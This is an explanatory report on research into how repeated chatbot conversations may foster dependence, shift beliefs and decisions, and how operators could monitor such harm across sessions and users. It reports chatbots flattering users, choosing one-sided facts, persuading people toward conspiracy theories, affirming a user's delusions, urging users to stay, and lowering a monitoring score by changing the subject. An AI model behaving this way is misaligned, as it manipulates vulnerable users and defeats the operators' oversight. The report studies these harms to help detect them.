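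The evidence that chatbots displace other people is weaker. Heavier users in the MIT and OpenAI trial socialized less, but this correlation has the same problems as those already described. In the British trial, people who discussed personal matters finished with slightly worse emotional health than people who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had only one session, the policy group had improved and the personal group had stayed about the same. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the personal conversations took time that could have gone to something better, though they did not randomly assign people to the one-session and month-long groups.

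### What a month of data can miss

Most of these studies lasted three to five weeks, and some changes take almost that long to appear. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 110 users of AI companions to chat once a week with a plain new chatbot. At first the users saw it quite differently from their own companion. Their impressions of the two started to converge only in the third week, so a two-week study would have missed the change.

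Slow changes also require large samples. If researchers measure the same people twice, the number they need for an 80% chance of detecting an average change is roughly

n = (2.8 / d)²,

where d is that average change divided by the standard deviation of people's individual changes. In the first five weeks of the 2024 experiment, d for dependence was 0.18 among the people who later returned for the follow-up, which gives about 240 people. Detecting a difference of that size *between* two groups would take about 480 people in each, and the experiment had 89 and 60. Its finding of no difference in dependence is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

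These trials also make dependence hard to measure because researchers paid participants to return every day, whereas a dependent person keeps returning when she would rather not. Kirk and colleagues partly addressed this by letting people choose, at the end, whether to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. 44% did, and the odds were twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single conversation. That suggests attachment, though it may only reflect politeness. A better test of dependence would be to see who continues after the payments stop, and who tries to quit and fails.

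The people who drop out of these studies may also be the ones whose results matter most. More than 60% of the people who enrolled in the MIT and OpenAI trial were left out of its results, some because they missed too many daily sessions. In the one-year follow-up, 74% of the people who did not return had reported a mental health condition, compared with 47% of those who returned. Both studies could have lost people who were struggling or people who had lost interest, and these losses would bias the results in opposite directions.

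Even a trial with no dropouts could be too small to detect rare harm reliably. If one person in 1,000 became severely dependent within a month (an invented rate), a trial of 981 people would have a 37% chance of including no such case.

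## How repeated conversations can shift beliefs and decisions

A chatbot can change someone's mind even if she never comes to depend on it. Suppose a teacher is wondering whether to leave her job and open a café. Most evenings she tells a chatbot what attracts her to the idea, and it replies with true points that support it: her savings would cover the first year's rent, the area has few cafés, and she is good with people. It would list the risks if she asked, but she seldom does. After two months she resigns. The chatbot may have talked her into it even though every reply was accurate.

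### Accurate replies that favor one side

In the simulation by Chandra and colleagues, a chatbot misled users just by choosing which facts to pass on. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* tested a similar kind of selection on 557 real people. They saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. A chatbot then gave them more examples. When the examples came from a random list of even numbers, 29.5% of people found the rule. When the chatbot chose even numbers that also fitted each person's current guess, such as 8-10-12 for someone who had guessed "goes up by two", only 8.4% found it. When GPT-5.1 ran the game without special instructions, 5.9% did.

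Mostly true statements can also lead people toward a false belief. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and had GPT-4o argue for or against it. When the model was free to lie, arguing for the theory raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing against it lowered belief by about as much. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments, arguing for the theory still raised belief by 4.55 points. An automated fact-check still rated 5.9% of the model's claims false, so true statements may not explain the whole effect. But about nine in ten of the theories were false, so largely accurate arguments were making people's beliefs less accurate.

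### The difference the chatbot makes

To say that a chatbot shifted someone's belief is to make a comparison:

shift = belief after using the chatbot − belief the same person would have had without it.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the chatbot, because the teacher can't live through the same two months twice. Her transcript records only what happened with it. Her messages might grow more enthusiastic every week because of the chatbot's replies, or because she was having a bad term at school. She may also have started the conversation when she felt most torn, and would have made up her mind anyway.

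"Without it" also needs a definition. Without the chatbot, she might have asked a friend, searched the web or dropped the idea, and the shift could differ in each case. For an operator deciding whether to withdraw a model version, the useful comparison is with the previous version.

Researchers can estimate the average shift a conversation causes by randomly assigning people to different conversations. Suppose average support for a career change rises from 50 to 65 among people who discuss it with a chatbot, and from 50 to 56 among similar people who discuss pets. The average shift caused by discussing the career change is then 9 points, the 15-point rise minus the 6-point rise that happened without that discussion. Like an error rate, this average doesn't show who was affected. Everyone might have shifted by 9 points, or three people in ten might have shifted by 30 and the rest not at all.

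### What one conversation can do

The largest experiments of this kind are about politics. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models try to persuade British adults on 707 issues, with 76,977 participants in all. They compared people's opinions afterwards with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Models that simply tried to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinion by 8.3 points on average, while models told to supply facts and evidence shifted it by 10.6.

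Newer models can be more persuasive than expert humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI shifted opinion by about 13 points, while elite competitive debaters shifted it by 8.3. The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can deliver. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' typing speed and message length, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had practiced against it.

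The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing errors, since the share of false claims was almost unrelated to how much they thought their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

In both sets of experiments, the researchers instructed the models to persuade, but most people's chatbots have no such instruction. The results are therefore better evidence of how persuasive a chatbot can be than of how much it sways someone who asks it for advice.

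Most of the effect also fades. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a small experiment reported in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot argued people into more lenient moral judgments, which they still held up to two weeks later.

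A decision can have lasting effects even after the belief behind it fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it, a conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence. About four and a half months later, the conversation had no detectable effect on a new donation, but the charity still had the money from the first. Similarly, the teacher's enthusiasm might fade by the autumn, but she would already have given up her job.

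An operator can't rely on changes in users' opinions to predict their decisions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI conversations raised the share of people signing a real petition by more than 10 percentage points, but the chatbot versions that changed attitudes most did not reliably change behavior most. Small changes in attitudes could therefore accompany larger changes in behavior, or the reverse.

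### Whether the effects add up

Nobody appears to have directly measured whether repeated conversations push the same belief further and further. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future work, and *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) notes that participants in such studies are often using the AI for the first time.

Results from single conversations are consistent with a very wide range of effects from repeated ones. Suppose one conversation shifts a belief by 10 points and 80% of any shift remains after each week. About 41% of the initial shift would then remain after four weeks, close to the 2025 result. The table gives the shift just after each weekly conversation under three assumptions about the effect of later conversations.

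| Weekly conversations so far | Each adds a full 10 points | Each only restores the original 10 points | Each adds half as much as the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 18 | 10 | 13 |
| 4 | 30 | 10 | 12 |
| 12 | 47 | 10 | 2 |

All three columns fit the same one-month result, but by the twelfth week the shift could be huge or almost gone. Assuming a steady 80% monthly loss is also too simple, because less than 1% of the effect would remain after five months, whereas the 2026 follow-up found 14% remaining after five to ten months. Some of the effect may therefore be long-lasting, which would make it easier for shifts to accumulate, though the two studies used different models and issues.

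Later conversations may have less effect than earlier ones, because a chatbot may run out of new arguments and may gain little from learning more about the person. In the 2025 experiments, giving models information about the user added only 0.43 points to their persuasive effect on average, and never more than 1. A chatbot with months of stored memories might gain more, but those experiments give little reason to assume so.

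Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing whether effects accumulate, in a three-week trial reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. People with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas, many of which involved something unwise, such as neglecting sleep.

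People's certainty in their own views stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks, and the sycophantic version left them no more certain than the neutral one. This is evidence against a rapid build-up of confidence. But participants chose a topic for each session from a list of 16, and the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations. Because the trial did not follow one opinion through repeated conversations, it can't show how 12 evenings of discussing the same café would affect someone's certainty.

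People did feel more understood by the chatbot as the weeks passed, especially if it was sycophantic. The gap between people's willingness to seek advice from the chatbot and from friends or family was 0.37 points smaller in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale. That difference appeared early and persisted. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that friends and family can correct a distorted judgment. A chatbot's influence might therefore grow, even without stronger arguments, because its users consult fewer people who disagree with it. The trial offers only limited support for this, since the sycophantic group spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did.

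In *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italian participants discussed one topic, such as climate change, with the same model once a week for four weeks. After each session, they rated how much the conversation had changed their opinion. The ratings do not record the direction of the change, so someone who moved 20 points one way and then 20 points back would report two changes despite ending where they began. Every participant talked to a chatbot, so the data provide no estimate of what people would have believed without one. Carrillo and colleagues published the conversations as a dataset for other researchers and did not report a trend across the four weeks.

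A proper test of whether repeated conversations shift beliefs and decisions would have people talk with a chatbot every week for several months. Researchers would randomly assign some people to discuss one real, undecided question with a chatbot that selects points to suit their leaning, some to discuss it with a balanced chatbot, and some to discuss an unrelated subject. Another group would discuss the question only once, so that researchers could distinguish an effect that builds up from a single lasting shift. The chatbots should have memory, as many real ones do, and the researchers should record decisions as well as opinions.

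Studies of repeated conversations would have to measure belief before and after each session, and again some weeks after the last. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) records beliefs turn by turn, but only in four-turn dialogues. Repeatedly stating an opinion may make people hold it more firmly, so some participants should report their beliefs only at the beginning and end of the study.

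Such a trial could probably be ethical if the questions were minor and the researchers corrected any misleading impression afterwards. In one of the conspiracy experiments, people who had heard the case for a theory then had a second conversation that corrected the false claims. Afterwards, they believed the theory 5.8 points less than before the experiment.

### What Anthropic found in real conversations

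The Claude study by Sharma and colleagues covers 1.5 million ordinary conversations from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for three ways a conversation could leave people less able to judge and act for themselves, which they call disempowerment. The rates of severe cases come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Distortion | What could happen to the user | Example of a severe case | Severe cases |
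|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | Beliefs become less accurate | Claude confirms a self-diagnosis of a rare disease without caveats | about 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Value judgment | Judgments move away from the person's real values | The user trusts only the chatbot's ethical guidance | about 1 in 2,100 |
| Action | Actions conflict with the person's values | The user hands over decisions in many parts of life | about 1 in 6,000 |

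These rates count conversations that could distort someone's beliefs, values or actions, whether or not they did. The researchers also looked for signs in the text that distortion had occurred. They found signs that people had adopted a false belief (reality distortion) in 0.048% of conversations, and that they had done something they regretted (action distortion) in 0.018%. They regard these figures as lower bounds, because someone who regrets taking a chatbot's advice may never go back to tell it.

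Claude Opus 4.5 rated the conversations on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe", and over 95% of its ratings in a check were within one level of a human's. This is a loose standard for rare cases, because a moderate conversation rated "severe" still counts as agreement. Moderate reality distortion occurred in about 1 in 245 conversations. If the model wrongly rated moderate conversations "severe" at even a tenth of that rate, or about 1 in 2,450 conversations, those errors would make up about half of the severe count.

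The researchers also recorded four "amplifying factors", which might make disempowerment more likely but are not disempowerment themselves. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations. Severe attachment to Claude appeared in 1 in 1,200, dependence on it for daily life in 1 in 2,500, and treating it as a supreme authority in 1 in 3,900, with some users calling it "Master". Conversations with more severe factors more often had potential for disempowerment. The same model rated both the factors and the potential for disempowerment from the same text, which may have strengthened the association.

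Reality distortion usually escalated during a conversation, as users built on each confirmation. The other two distortions more often stayed steady, with people returning for a verdict or an instruction at each new step. But the study did not follow people across conversations, so if the teacher discussed her café in 40 short sessions, each might look mild. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards also work mainly on individual exchanges and suggests studying users over time.

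The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 older interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a change in what people discussed can't fully explain the increase. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 came out around June, but the increase took several months, and users may also have become more willing to confide. Better models may also have given people fewer ordinary mistakes to complain about, leaving troubling conversations as a larger share of the ratings. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these causes.

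For each of the three distortions, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs up from users than average. This matters because developers can train models on such ratings, as OpenAI did for the GPT-4o update it withdrew. The share of thumbs up fell below average when there were signs that a user had acted on a distorted value judgment or a script from Claude.

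This reversal is weaker evidence of later regret than it appears. The researchers compared different conversations rather than asking the same people twice. They also identified some of these cases by users' expressions of regret, so low ratings were almost guaranteed. The result for reality distortion is more informative, because people who seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it still gave above-average ratings. Developers who rely on user complaints could therefore miss such cases for a long time.

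### When influence is welcome

People often ask a chatbot for advice because they want it to influence them. In the Claude conversations, users typically sought the verdicts and scripts that worried the researchers. They asked what to do or whether they were wrong, and accepted the answers with little resistance. Deferring to someone who knows more, such as a doctor, is often sensible.

Influence can also make beliefs more accurate. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested how conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories, in two experiments with 2,193 American adults. The conversations still reduced belief when participants knew beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and when the AI was instructed only to inform them. The effect shrank substantially only when the AI had to persuade without facts or reasoned arguments. An operator who treated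 every large shift in belief as harm might withdraw a chatbot version because it corrected people's mistakes.

That is a good reason not to measure harm by the size of a shift, but it doesn't show that everyday influence is harmless. In those experiments, the researchers chose the direction of influence, usually toward the truth. When people ask a chatbot about their own lives, their existing opinion often determines that direction.

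Users' approval is a poor guide to whether a chatbot's influence is helpful. In the other conspiracy experiments, people thought the AI made stronger arguments and was more collaborative when it promoted a conspiracy theory than when it argued against one. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three chatbots, 54.6% preferred to continue with the sycophantic one, mainly because they felt it understood them and was easy to talk to.

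Accuracy is a better test when there are facts to check, but the teacher's decision has no correct answer. Someone could instead ask whether she would stand by it after hearing the strongest points the chatbot left out. If she would, the chatbot may have helped her reach a decision that was her own. If she would feel misled, its influence was probably harmful even if every reply was true.

A developer could also describe the same situation to a chatbot twice, once as a teacher who hopes to resign and once as a teacher who hopes to stay. If the chatbot gives the first teacher mainly reasons to resign and the second mainly reasons to stay, it is probably following the user's wishes more than the evidence. The developer could run this test before release, without knowing which choice is correct. The test would miss a chatbot that pushed everyone toward resigning. Some difference between the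 two replies would also be reasonable, because wanting to leave a job is itself a reason to leave.

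## What could be measured per session and per user

Describing the same café to a chatbot twice can expose a bias before release, but it doesn't measure how a live model version affects its users. To measure that, an operator can look at the chatbot's replies, the user's messages and habits, and what happens in the user's life. The replies are the easiest to measure but the furthest from the harm. The harm happens in the user's life, almost none of which the operator sees.

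The table lists some candidate indicators. A session-level indicator has one value per conversation, and a user-level indicator has one value per person per period, such as a week.

| Where to look | Indicator | Unit | How to compute it | What it could catch | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | Repeated affirmation | Session | Share of replies that endorse the user's claim | A chatbot that never questions a delusion | The user is often right |
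| Replies | Failure to recover | Session | After an unsafe reply, share of the next five that are also unsafe | A chatbot that stays on a bad course | Few sessions contain an unsafe reply to start from |
| Messages | Rising certainty | Session | Slope of a certainty score across the user's messages | A belief that hardens | Learning something true also makes people more certain |
| Messages | Exclusive attachment | User-week | Whether the user says they prefer the chatbot to people | Withdrawal from friends | Jokes and fiction |
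| Habits | Night-time use | User-week | Share of messages sent from midnight to 5 a.m., minus the user's usual share | Lost sleep | Shift work, travel or a new baby |
| Habits | Drift to emotional purposes | User-month | Share of sessions about feelings, minus the share in the first month | Growing dependence | A bereavement looks the same |
| Life | Survey answers | User-month | Change in loneliness, sleep or control over use | Harm that leaves no trace in the text | The worst affected may not answer |
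| Life | Clinical records | User-year | New admissions or diagnoses among users who consent | Severe illness | Cases are rare, and the illness may have come first |

The one-year follow-up supports tracking whether people use chatbots for emotional purposes, because this was more closely linked to problematic use than frequency of use was. The evidence for most of the other measures is weaker.

### The chatbot's replies

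*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) argues for starting with the chatbot's replies, because chat logs don't contain the harm itself. The team chose eight behaviors that could plausibly lead to harm and that a judge can recognize in a single reply. In four of them, the chatbot claims to have consciousness, emotions, a body or a human past. In the other four, it asks the user to stay for the chatbot's sake, presents itself as better than human company, promises to agree with the user no matter what, or helps the user spy on someone.

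To save money, a cheap classifier screens every reply, and a judge model checks only those the classifier selects. On human-labeled test replies, 86% of the system's flags were correct (precision), and it found 76% of the real cases (sensitivity), averaged over the eight behaviors. In a sample of ordinary conversations, it flagged 1.5% of replies. That figure may be wrong, because the judge model alone flagged only 0.4%, and the combined system should flag only replies that the judge also flags.

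In the *DelusionEval* conversations, flagged replies tended to follow one another. After a reply in which the chatbot claimed emotions, the next reply did so 3.6 times as often as chance would predict, and for appeals to the user to stay, the figure was 7.3. This doesn't prove that one such reply leads to another. If one conversation in ten has the behavior in half of its replies and the rest never have it, the overall rate is 5%, but the chance of a second flag right after a first is 50%. The explanation hardly matters to an operator, because either way a few conversations contain most of the flags.

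The eight behaviors leave out a lot. The chatbot that told the man for six weeks that the number plates were interesting never claimed to be conscious or begged him to stay, so this system would probably have flagged nothing. To catch that case, an operator would have to count how often the chatbot affirmed what the user said.

Adler did this for Allan Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT, using classifiers that OpenAI and MIT had published in March 2025, two months before the conversation began. According to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*, Adler ran them on a sample of 200 messages. They marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing constant agreement and more than 90% as affirming that Brooks was unique. Adler concluded that if anyone at OpenAI had been using these tools, "the concerning signs were there". Landymore noted in *Former OpenAI Employee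 Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that OpenAI had not said whether it was using them.

So the classifiers could describe a spiral that was already known. Finding an unknown one is harder, because chatbots also agree with people in harmless conversations, such as those about kitchens or cover letters. An operator would need to know how many ordinary users' transcripts also reach 85%. If one user in 1,000 had such a transcript (an invented figure), ChatGPT would have a million such users a week.

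Failure to recover is harder to dismiss than affirmation, because it begins with a clearly bad reply. Some of Weilnhammer and colleagues' simulated conversations recovered after the risk had risen, so the measure could show which chatbot versions correct themselves. The operator would have to check several later replies, because the corrections in Luthra's experiments wore off within a few turns.

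### From a score per turn to a number per session

If a judge scores every turn in a session, the average score can be badly misleading. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compared generations of GPT models in emotional conversations, including one in which a 17-year-old discloses self-harm. GPT-4o averaged 6.76 for recognizing the crisis, where higher is better, but one of its replies scored 3.6. Scores in these tests routinely returned to 9 or 10 in the last few turns, which raised the averages. An operator should therefore record each session's worst score as well as its mean.

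Neither number shows whether the session was getting worse. For that, the operator can fit a straight line to the scores. If sₜ is the risk score at turn t, and t̄ and s̄ are the averages of t and sₜ, then

slope = Σ(t − t̄)(sₜ − s̄) / Σ(t − t̄)².

Shimgekar and colleagues calculated slopes like this for their simulated users. Their classifier, which they trained on Reddit posts, scores text from 0 to 1 for delusion-related language. In conversations with GPT-5, the users they built from posts about experiences such as paranoia averaged 0.75, with a slope of +0.021 per turn. The comparison users averaged 0.37, with a slope of −0.013.

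At a slope of +0.021 per turn, a user whose score was 0.75 would reach the scale's maximum of 1 in 12 turns. The score of a user who began the session fully convinced of a delusion couldn't rise, so an operator who watched only slopes would group that user with users who have no delusions. The score also measures language, so a user who describes feeling unreal because they want help with it would score high.

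Slopes from short sessions are mostly noise. Suppose individual scores scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.15 (an invented figure). For a session of n turns, the standard error of the slope is then

0.15 / √(n(n² − 1)/12),

which is 0.003 for 34 turns but 0.017 for ten, almost as large as the slope that Shimgekar and colleagues found. The man with the number plates had 60 sessions of about ten turns each. To see his belief harden, the operator would have to average the scores in each session and fit a line through the 60 averages, which would make the slope a user-level indicator.

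The operator could also count the turns until the first high-risk cue, such as a reply that endorses a delusion or a message that mentions suicide. *When Support Crosses the Line* (2026) tested chatbots' ethical boundaries in Chinese mental health support and found that, for most models, most violations came after the first reply. Models built specially for mental health support did worse than general-purpose open models, and often gave a good first reply but worse ones later. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) recommends reporting this "time-to-breach" together with the violation rate. About half of the violations it recorded were overly certain reassurances, so these would be a reasonable first cue to look for.

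Most real sessions end before any cue appears, which complicates the count. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable chatbot behavior, measures the share of whole conversations with at least one violation. In live traffic, a chatbot version would score worse on that measure simply because people talked to it for longer.

Medical researchers face a similar problem when patients leave a trial before anything has happened to them. They use the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) applies to conversations. The estimated chance of getting past turn t without a cue is

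S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁)(1 − d₂/n₂) … (1 − dₜ/nₜ),

where nᵢ is the number of sessions that reach turn i without a cue and dᵢ is the number that have their first cue at that turn.

Suppose an operator follows 100 sessions. Two have their first cue at turn 5, so S is 0.98. Another 58 end without a cue before turn 20. Of the 40 that reach turn 20, four have their first cue there, and S falls to 0.98 × 0.90, or about 0.88. Six of the 100 sessions had a cue, but the estimated risk for someone who talks for 20 turns is about 12%.

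This estimate assumes that the sessions that ended early would have been as risky as the others if they had continued. That is doubtful, because people in a crisis may stay much longer than people with a quick question. The 12% therefore better reflects the risk for people who stay than for the average user. The estimate also ignores everything after the first cue, so it counts a session that recovers immediately the same as one that keeps getting worse.

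### Counting flagged users

The simplest user-level indicator is the share of user-weeks flagged:

share flagged = user-weeks with a flag / all user-weeks.

The operator has to decide how many flagged messages it takes to flag a user-week. If one is enough, heavy users will trigger many false alarms. A judge that wrongly flags one message in 5,000 will flag 0.5% of people who send 25 messages a week, which is about the average for ChatGPT, and 9.5% of people who send 500. Requiring two flagged messages would cut these figures to about 0.001% and 0.5% if the judge's mistakes were independent. They often won't be, because a judge that mistakes a novelist's dialogue for a delusion once will probably do it again that week.

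Even a false positive rate of 0.5% is a serious problem when real cases are rare. Suppose OpenAI's estimate is right and 0.07% of weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose also that a detector finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else (the detector's rates are invented). The table gives the results for a million user-weeks, before and after a bad update doubles the number of real cases.

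| | Before | After real cases double |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 700 | 1,400 |
| Real cases flagged | 560 | 1,120 |
| Other user-weeks flagged by mistake | 4,997 | 4,993 |
| All flagged user-weeks | 5,557 | 6,113 |
| Share of flags that are right | 10% | 18% |

At first, about one flag in ten is right. When the number of real cases doubles, the share of user-weeks flagged rises by only 10%, from 0.56% to 0.61%.

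With a million user-weeks, random variation in the number of flags is about 75 either way, so an increase of 556 would be easy to distinguish from chance. But the operator couldn't tell what had caused it. The number of flags would rise by about the same amount if the detector's false positive rate rose from 0.50% to 0.56%, perhaps because a popular new television series had people discussing conspiracies.

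Human reviewers can separate the two explanations. They check a random sample of the flagged user-weeks and another of the unflagged ones, and the operator calculates

real cases = flagged × share of flagged confirmed + unflagged × share of unflagged found to be real.

Before the update, this gives 5,557 × 10.1% + 994,443 × 0.014%, or 560 + 140, the correct total of 700. Checking the flagged user-weeks takes fairly little work. Among 500 of them, reviewers would confirm about 50 before the update and 92 after it. The estimated number of real cases among the flags would double, as it should, even though the number of flags had barely changed.

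Reviewers would have to read 10,000 unflagged user-weeks to find one or two missed cases. The operator could instead concentrate on user-weeks that scored just below the cutoff, or assume that the detector still finds 80% of cases and divide 560 by 0.8. That assumption would fail if a new version led people to express their delusions in new ways that the detector was less likely to catch. In their tests on real conversations, Akpinar and colleagues also had people check only flagged replies, so they could estimate precision but not sensitivity or how common the behaviors were.

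Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly confirmed 5% of the false flags, they would add about 250 cases to each column, and the doubling would look like a 70% rise. Their actual error rate may be higher, since the clinicians who worked with OpenAI often disagreed with one another.

The share flagged treats someone with one flag the same as someone with 50. To see how unevenly the flags fall, an operator can calculate

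concentration = flags on the most-flagged tenth of flagged users / all flags.

In an earlier example, 100 flagged users had a total of 360 flagged messages. If each user had about the same number, the concentration would be about 10%. If 90 users had one each and the other ten had 27 each, it would be 75%, and the operator would know to look at those ten.

Concentration can fall while things get worse. Suppose the ten people still have 27 flags each, and a bad update adds 180 people with one flag each. Concentration drops from 75% to 53%. Operators should therefore report concentration alongside the share of user-weeks flagged and the number of people with, say, ten or more flags. They should also check whether those people simply write more than everyone else.

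### Asking people and checking their records

All these numbers come from text and usage logs. Hamilton Morrin of King's College London and colleagues argue in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026) that evaluators should score whole dialogues and also track the people having them.

They argue for evaluating whole dialogues because risk usually builds up over many exchanges. They compare checking only the final reply to offering alcohol programs only to people with visible jaundice. They also point out that medical schools judge trainee doctors on a whole interview with an actor, not on its last sentence. An evaluation of a chatbot should report when the first risky cue appears, whether the chatbot challenges a belief and keeps challenging it, and how the user's certainty changes. Many current tests stop after about five turns, while harmful spirals can run to hundreds of exchanges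 over weeks, so researchers would also have to check the short tests against long conversations.

Morrin and colleagues argue for tracking the person on the grounds that nobody can reliably read a mental state from a transcript. An agitated person and a calm one can write much the same thing. Some of the patients at highest risk say the least, and some whose thoughts seem completely detached from reality are no danger to anyone. After a short conversation, the researchers would ask people how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their view, how agitated they are and how strongly they want to continue. They would then find out how each person slept and what that person did next.

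For severe harm, they want clinicians to report suspected cases, invite patients to donate their transcripts and, with consent, link the transcripts to health records of events such as hospital admissions, medication changes and self-harm. The debate still relies heavily on anecdotes, and these data would provide denominators.

Tracking each user over time could also change what counts as a success. A chatbot that abruptly ends a conversation about suicide passes most per-response checks. But psychotherapy patients whose treatment ends early tend to do worse, and calls to crisis lines often help people while the contact lasts. Morrin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence doesn't prove chatbot refusals are harmful. It is still a good reason to find out whether the person got help after the chat ended.

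Their article is an opinion piece with no new data. The argument for scoring dialogues fits the replays and simulations described earlier. The argument for tracking people seems even stronger, because a better judge model wouldn't supply the missing information. But tracking depends on who agrees to take part, and a woman who hides her chatbot use from her husband may not fill in a survey about it.

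Random surveys are also a poor way to find rare conditions. At a prevalence of 0.07%, a random survey of 10,000 users would include about seven people with signs of psychosis or mania, even if everyone replied. Such surveys work better for common problems, such as lost sleep. For rare ones, an operator could invite flagged users to take the survey, along with a random sample of unflagged users.

News reports miss nearly all harmful chatbot conversations. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) tried to count the conversations in which Americans sought support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged these or failed to discourage them. A public database of AI incidents contained two cases for 2024 and six for 2025. The researchers combined OpenAI's figures with estimates of user numbers and arrived at 2.4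 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

Those millions are probably much too high, because the researchers applied failure rates from OpenAI's deliberately difficult tests to all such conversations. But even if the true figure for 2025 were a hundredth of their estimate, the database would have missed almost all of the failures. Mengesha and colleagues note that such databases favor sudden, dramatic events over chronic and private ones. By their estimates, the failure rate fell from 60% to 33%, but the number of conversations on these subjects tripled, so the number of failures grew by two-thirds. An operator therefore needs to know both the failure rate and the number of failures.

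### Carrying warning signs from one session to the next

To calculate any user-level indicator, an operator has to connect a person's sessions. OpenAI already does this for a narrower purpose with its safety summaries of May 2026, the notes that carry warning signs into later conversations. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes, which OpenAI keeps for a limited time and ChatGPT uses only when they bear on a serious safety concern. They are separate from the memory feature that personalizes replies. If someone tells ChatGPT on Monday that he wants to hurt a colleague and asks on Thursday how to find out where a person parks, a note can help ChatGPT connect the two messages.

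In OpenAI's tests across separate conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant's safe responses improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement, for example, could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

OpenAI also rated the notes in more than 4,000 evaluations. The notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score is a concern because one mistaken note can affect every session that draws on it. In ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without the notes.

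OpenAI's notes cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. The company says it may extend similar methods to biology and cybersecurity, but doesn't mention delusions or dependence. The man with the number plates would get no note unless he became suicidal or threatening. Extending the notes to cases like his would be difficult, because they would have to record judgments about a person, such as "the user is becoming dependent", and not just facts about a conversation, such as "the user said he wants to die".

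OpenAI presents the summaries as a way to improve replies. An operator could also use them as an indicator by counting how many users of each model version receive their first summary in a given week.

### Privacy, gaming and users who were already ill

An operator that tracks users for weeks collects something close to a health record on them, even though most came for ordinary tasks such as writing an email. Shimgekar and colleagues call scores like theirs "health-adjacent data" and want companies to obtain consent and explain what they infer. Akpinar and colleagues would score only the chatbot's replies, encrypt the results, restrict access to them and keep them no longer than necessary. They also warn against using flags to judge individual users. Scoring only the replies gives limited privacy, because a reply that offers sympathy for suicidal thoughts reveals that the user has them.

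The operator can decide about a model version using totals, without knowing users' names. It could store each person's flags under a random identifier, compute the totals at the end of the week and delete everything else. Measuring trends over several weeks would require storing the data for longer.

Human checks are harder to reconcile with privacy. Akpinar and colleagues suggest validating a detector on synthetic and outside data, without routinely having people read live conversations. They concede that the detector's calibration may not carry over to live traffic. In the rare-event example, a drift of 0.06 percentage points in the false positive rate was enough to look like a doubling of real cases, so synthetic data alone would not be good enough. The operator would also need some real conversations, preferably from users who had agreed to human review, though these users may not be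 typical.

Any of these measures could also lose its value once developers try to improve it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. If a developer trained a model never to claim emotions, the Microsoft team's system would flag it less often even if it kept flattering people. When Shimgekar and colleagues gave GPT-5 the user's current score at each turn, the slope went from +0.021 to −0.019. This is encouraging as a treatment, but the score is then no longer an independent check, because a chatbot can lower it by changing the subject without changing what the person believes.

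Companies also choose what to publish. Adler, quoted by Santa Clara University, warns that AI companies are more inclined to release material that reflects well on them. Georgetown Law (2025) points out that OpenAI did not explain in detail how it identified troubled conversations or commit to updating its figures regularly. Operators could reduce both problems by keeping one judge model out of training and letting outsiders run it. Surveys that ask users about outcomes such as sleep would also help, because improving someone's sleep is much harder for a model than learning to avoid a phrase.

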